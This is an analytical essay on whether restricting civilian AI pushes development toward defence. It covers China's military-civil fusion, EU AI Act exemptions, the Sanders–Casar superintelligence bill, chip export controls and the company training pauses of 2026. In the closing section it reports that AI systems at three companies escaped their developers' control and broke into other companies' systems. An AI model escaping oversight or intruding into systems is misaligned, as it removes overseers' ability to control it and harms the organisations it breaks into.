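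China has made such cooperation a national policy, called military–civil fusion, which aims to have the armed forces, companies and universities share technology, staff and facilities. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examined AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of 338 suppliers that had won at least two, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. So the Chinese military also buys much of its AI from private firms, although many of these contracts were for applications and give little evidence of who could train a frontier model. The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles than the American one if it told a company to work only for the military, but it would still have to replace the company's income.

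### The Manhattan Project comparison

Some officials already describe AI as a state project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites both as signs of how common the nuclear comparison has become and argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

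She criticises the comparison partly because different people make the dangerous decision. Only the American president can order a nuclear launch, whereas the heads of AI companies decide whether to release a model, and the harm comes later, when many different people misuse it. She accepts that the comparison is useful as a warning about leaving enormous responsibility to single individuals. But she wants the government to have the space and time to deal with AI's risks, and talk of a new Manhattan Project encourages haste.

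Her distinction complicates the argument over redirecting AI development to defence. A secret state project would not release its AI to the public, so it could prevent some of the misuse she describes. It would also move decisions from a few company heads to a few officials, and outsiders would find it harder to object. Whether that is safer depends on how much of the danger comes from the public's use of AI and how much from the developer's.

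The Manhattan Project is also a weak guide to whether a state AI project would be feasible. It did not have to replace an existing atomic bomb industry. Its managers could recruit physicists who had few other well-funded places to work, and they had a definite product to finish. A state AI project would start with much more working technology but have no clear stopping point. The Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s, which had a similarly broad aim, absorbed money for a decade. A closer parallel might be a government that took over Boeing and had to keep designing better airliners without airlines to buy them.

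Without customers, the state would have to fund all the research itself. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year, including $20 billion on serving customers, and earns $40 billion from them. Its investors cover the remaining $10 billion. A state that took it over and stopped civilian sales would save the $20 billion but lose the $40 billion, so it would have to pay $30 billion a year for the same research. A rich country could manage that in an emergency, but the spending would be harder to justify after ten years, particularly if its rival had slowed down.

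Customers also discover what a model can do and where it fails. Before Anthropic offered Mythos on the government cloud, participants in its pilot scheme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, according to unwire.hk. The count is their own, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Still, a single ministry would struggle to try a model on so many different systems. The Pentagon also lacks enough people to test the models it already buys. Kane and Chaudhry complain that it added vendors without adding the staff, legal capacity or facilities to evaluate them, and that the June memorandum neither assigned that work to an office nor funded it.

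The loss of open research would take the longest to show. Staff on a secret project could still read everything published before the restriction and whatever foreigners published afterwards, and could use foreign models that anyone could download. The project might lose little for a year or two. Later, its staff would have fewer outside results to borrow, and universities would be training fewer people whom it could hire. If Chinese developers went on publishing, the Pentagon might end up adapting Chinese models, which it would also have to check for hidden faults.

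## What present restrictions on AI cover, and what followed them

The AI restrictions that governments have adopted so far are much milder than a ban on commercial development. The European Union regulates what companies sell, and the United States limits which chips companies may export to China. Stricter rules exist only as bills and drafts. The rules and proposals differ widely in how they treat armed forces, and the few that have taken effect provide some early evidence on whether restricting civilian AI moves its development to defence.

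### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of general-purpose models also have duties, which are stricter for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (text reproduced in *Article 2*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, so it covers private arms manufacturers as well as defence ministries. It also covers systems that nobody has put on the European market, if their output is used in Europe only for those purposes. An American company could therefore use AI to analyse drone footage for a European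 army without coming under the Act.

An earlier draft was less clear about private firms. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that the draft left unclear how the rules would apply to systems that companies developed for armies before any government had ordered them. It also asked whether peacekeeping would count as a military purpose. The final wording resolves the first question in the companies' favour. According to Verfassungsblog, negotiators agreed on that wording only in the last stage of talks between the EU institutions.

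The introductory notes to the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, justify excluding defence on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and that international law is a better framework for military AI. These reasons have little to do with whether military AI is safe. Even if the EU had wanted to bind its members' armies, it had limited power to do so.

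The same notes explain how the rules treat dual-use systems. Because of that treatment, *AI governance for defense and national security*, a page by the compliance software company Modulos, calls the exemption "narrower than it looks". The table applies the rules to invented cases.

| Invented case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Target-recognition software for armies only | No |
| Recruitment software for both companies and an army | Yes, the maker must comply |
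| Military software that the police later adopt | Yes, once the police use it |
| A commercial chatbot that an army adopts | Not to the army's use, but still to the maker's civilian sales |

A company can avoid the Act only by giving up its civilian customers. If it makes €2 million a year from them and compliance costs €300,000, leaving the civilian market would lose it far more than it saved. The exemption therefore encourages a move into defence mainly among companies with very little civilian business.

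The exemption in Article 2(3) has two uncertain boundaries. It refers to AI "systems", while the Act treats general-purpose models as a separate category, so it is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a company trained only for an army. National security is also hard to distinguish in practice from public security, such as ordinary policing, according to Verfassungsblog. The EU's highest court has held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, and a future ruling could narrow the exemption.

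The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not national defence. European Commission (2025), a proposal about the EU's participation in the treaty, attributes this exclusion to the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which keeps defence outside its work. The negotiators therefore did not need to decide that military AI deserved special treatment.

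The negotiators did have to decide whether the treaty would cover national security, and they let states exclude that too. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the treaty's official commentary applies this exclusion to any kind of entity. Unlike the defence clause, the exclusion requires that the excluded activities still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL told SecurityWeek that the treaty had so many caveats that she doubted anyone could enforce it. SecurityWeek added that a government can describe almost anything as national security when international tensions are high.

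Both European texts restrict only civilian AI, and neither requires companies to stop developing AI. Their effects can therefore show only whether moderate regulation pushes firms towards defence.

### Whether the Act pushed firms into defence

There is no public evidence that any company moved to defence work because of the AI Act. Several companies have taken on more defence work since 2024, but other explanations fit better than the Act.

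Mistral, the leading French developer, announced a partnership with the defence company Helsing in February 2025, and France's armed forces ministry agreed in early 2026 to use Mistral's models. Mistral kept its civilian customers, and the Act still applied to the products it sold them. Helsing has worked on defence since its founding in 2021, three years before the Act took effect.

The Act's heaviest duties also come too late to explain any move to defence so far. Lawmakers have postponed them, and according to Modulos they will begin to apply to most kinds of high-risk civilian system on 2 December 2027. A company might act early to avoid a future cost, but it would need a strong reason to abandon civilian customers years in advance.

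Meanwhile, European governments were spending far more on defence in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection. The European Defence Agency put the member states' total at €343 billion in 2024, 19% more than the year before. Such large and growing budgets would have attracted AI companies even without any AI regulation.

American companies also moved toward military work, though no comparable law applied to them at home. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. These companies also sell in Europe, so the comparison is imperfect, but their decisions suggest that much of the European shift would have happened without the European law.

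A better test will be possible once the high-risk duties apply. Makers of recruitment software, for example, will face them, while most makers of warehouse software will not, although both can compete for the same growing defence budgets. If companies subject to the duties then moved into exclusively military work more often than the others, the Act would be a plausible cause.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

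The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go much further by pausing development. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to the bill's official section-by-section summary, cited in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin immediately and end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

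In the shorter summary by Sanders and Casar, the superintelligence ban applies to every "person or entity". Neither that summary nor Stan's account of the bill settles whether an "entity" can be a federal agency or a classified programme, and the available clues conflict.

American courts generally presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in 2019, when it ruled that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could use certain procedures to challenge a patent. "Entity" is a broader word, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Congress would have named the armed forces if it had meant to bind them.

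The penalties and procedures also seem designed for companies. Entities that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", which can hardly apply to the Air Force. According to Roll Call, firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, but a military system might never be deployed publicly. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison fits a civilian-only restriction, since the government lawfully makes nuclear weapons but forbids private citizens to make them.

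Other parts of the bill make more sense if it does bind the government. It would direct the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, and other countries would be unlikely to accept one that exempted the Pentagon. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear weapons. If this ban applied to federal agencies, the government's weapons laboratories could not use such a system. Sponsors who intended that would probably expect opposition, but their summary does not mention the laboratories.

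If "entity" includes federal agencies, the bill is a general domestic restriction, though it would still need inspectors with access to classified sites. If it doesn't, the bill restricts only civilian AI and meets one of the main conditions of the redirection argument. A clause naming federal agencies and their contractors would settle the question.

The definition of superintelligence also matters to the armed forces. Sanders and Casar's summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. The press release of 23 September, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains". An opponent could argue that the first wording covers some models already in military use. The second would make it easier for the armed forces to keep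 them.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. They wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won both chambers in the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then has to be reintroduced. A later Congress would also have to win over President Trump, who told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", or override his veto. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

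### Proposals that name the military

Other American bills clearly cover the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would "provide for secure and accountable use" of AI by the Department of Defense. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Armed Services. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, from the same month, would require a human commander to have the final say over what autonomous weapons do. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports that Schiff's bill would also require detailed records of how the military chose its targets.

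These bills restrict how the armed forces use AI but leave them largely free to develop it. If the bills passed alongside a pause on companies, the Pentagon could still train a frontier model as long as it used the model within the rules, so the pause would not be a general restriction.

MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, restricts AI development itself, by militaries as well as companies. Its limit on training runs is a tenth of the threshold for the American Sanders–Casar pause, so it would prohibit a model like DeepSeek-R1, which would be too small for the pause to cover.

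At the speed that MIRI's draft agreement assigns to an H100 chip, 1,000 H100s running continuously at full speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in just under four months. They would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which almost any defence ministry could afford. The draft would require the site that held them to be open to international inspectors. Sanders and Casar's summary tasks the new department with monitoring frontier AI at every stage, but describes no access to military computers.

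The MIRI draft is more complete partly because it is a proposal by researchers, who did not need to win votes. It shows that drafting a rule for armed forces is possible, but no army has had to comply with it, so it gives no evidence of what they would do under one.

### Chip export controls and China

The American controls on chip exports have had more time to produce results. In October 2022 the US government stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It had already restricted sales to the Chinese military, but the new rules also covered civilian buyers because officials thought that chips sold to a company could easily reach the army. The controls were therefore a general restriction on China, but they did not limit purchases by American companies or armed forces.

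If restriction moves work across borders, Chinese effort to make chips should have risen above its earlier trend. The table gives spending on chipmaking equipment in China, from the trade association SEMI, and Nvidia's sales to China and Hong Kong, from the company's accounts. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so each of its sales figures covers most of the calendar year shown.

| Year | Chipmaking equipment, in billions of dollars | Nvidia's sales, in billions of dollars |
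|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 18.7 | 3.9 |
| 2021 | 29.6 | 7.1 |
| 2022 | 28.3 | 5.8 |
| 2023 | 36.6 | 10.3 |
| 2024 | 49.6 | 17.1 |

Spending on equipment rose by 119% in the two years to 2021, before the controls, and by 75% in the two years after 2022, so it is unclear how much of the later rise was a response to them. Some of the later purchases were also stockpiling by firms that expected tighter rules, and the figures include foreign-owned factories in China.

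Nvidia's sales to China almost tripled after the United States began to restrict them, because Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits and worldwide demand for AI chips surged. In the year before the controls, China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue. Had it kept that share, it would have bought about $34 billion of Nvidia products in the last year of the table, twice what it did buy. This comparison is crude, because China's share might have fallen anyway, but it suggests that the controls reduced purchases. Smuggling made up part of the difference. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips reached China illegally in 2024.

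China planned for self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and the following year adopted a target of making 70% of the chips it needed by 2025. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second (2019) and 344 billion in its third (May 2024). If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan. On that assumption, the controls could explain at most 44 billion of the 140 billion increase, or less than a third. Two rounds are a poor basis for a trend, and any estimate of the controls' effect depends heavily on how much the fund would have grown without them.

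China already had a basic ability to make 7-nanometre chips before the controls, so the 7-nanometre Huawei phone chip that Muhammad Amir cites is also weak evidence of migration. In July 2022, three months before the controls, the analysis firm TechInsights found that the phone chip's manufacturer, SMIC, had been shipping a 7-nanometre bitcoin-mining chip for about a year.

Before October 2022, the United States had already put Huawei (in 2019) and SMIC (in 2020) on a trade blacklist and pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China. Some of the rapid growth before 2022 may have been a reaction to these measures. A longer comparison would have to begin before 2019, when the industry was smaller and Chinese companies had little reason to prefer local suppliers.

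Chinese companies' choice of chips is better evidence of redirection. Before the restrictions, most preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and easier to program. As Nvidia's best chips became unavailable, developers began to buy Huawei's, and their orders gave Huawei the money and experience to improve its chips. The Chinese government encouraged the switch, and when the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. The controls may therefore have changed Chinese policy in a way that relaxing them could not undo, although a government committed to self-sufficiency might have protected Huawei anyway.

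The redirected production replaced only part of what China had lost. A senior American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Chinese developers also complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

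None of this shows that China's military did more AI work because of the controls. Its published budget grew by 7.1% in 2022 and by 7.2% in each of the next three years, but the figures do not show how much went to AI. Researchers at Georgetown University found 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records for 2020, nearly all of them American-designed. The military therefore lost a supplier, as civilian buyers did. It may have been able to claim scarce chips ahead of civilian users, which would raise its share of the chips without increasing the overall supply.

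### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped their control and broken into other companies' systems. A 3 September press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, noted that all three had promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards proved inadequate. It accused them of taking no meaningful steps to honour those promises.

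That was too sweeping, because two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already paused some training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

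There is no evidence that any of these pauses moved work to the military. No public report describes engineers leaving the paused projects for defence work, or a Pentagon programme taking them over.

Versions of ChatGPT became available to the Pentagon's 3 million staff around the end of August, just after OpenAI's first pause, but the rollout continued earlier work and was not a response to the pause. OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract since 2025, and the department had announced early in 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to its platform. A shift to the Pentagon was even less likely at Anthropic, because the department was removing the company's products at the time.

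The pauses are a weak test of the redirection argument. The companies kept their staff and computers, so none became available for a defence ministry to hire or rent. Everyone expected the work to resume. The Pentagon could continue to use the models it had, and two weeks is too short to plan a replacement, let alone build one.

If OpenAI's first pause had left 500 engineers without work for two weeks, it would have freed about 19 engineer-years of labour. Even if a quarter of that had gone to defence, it would have been only about five engineer-years, too little to show up in any budget or employment figure.

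The pauses also differed from a civilian-only restriction because a company that stops training a model or delays its release does so for every customer, including the Pentagon. A law that halted commercial training but allowed it under defence contracts would let a company choose between stopping and continuing for the military, a choice nobody faced in August or September.
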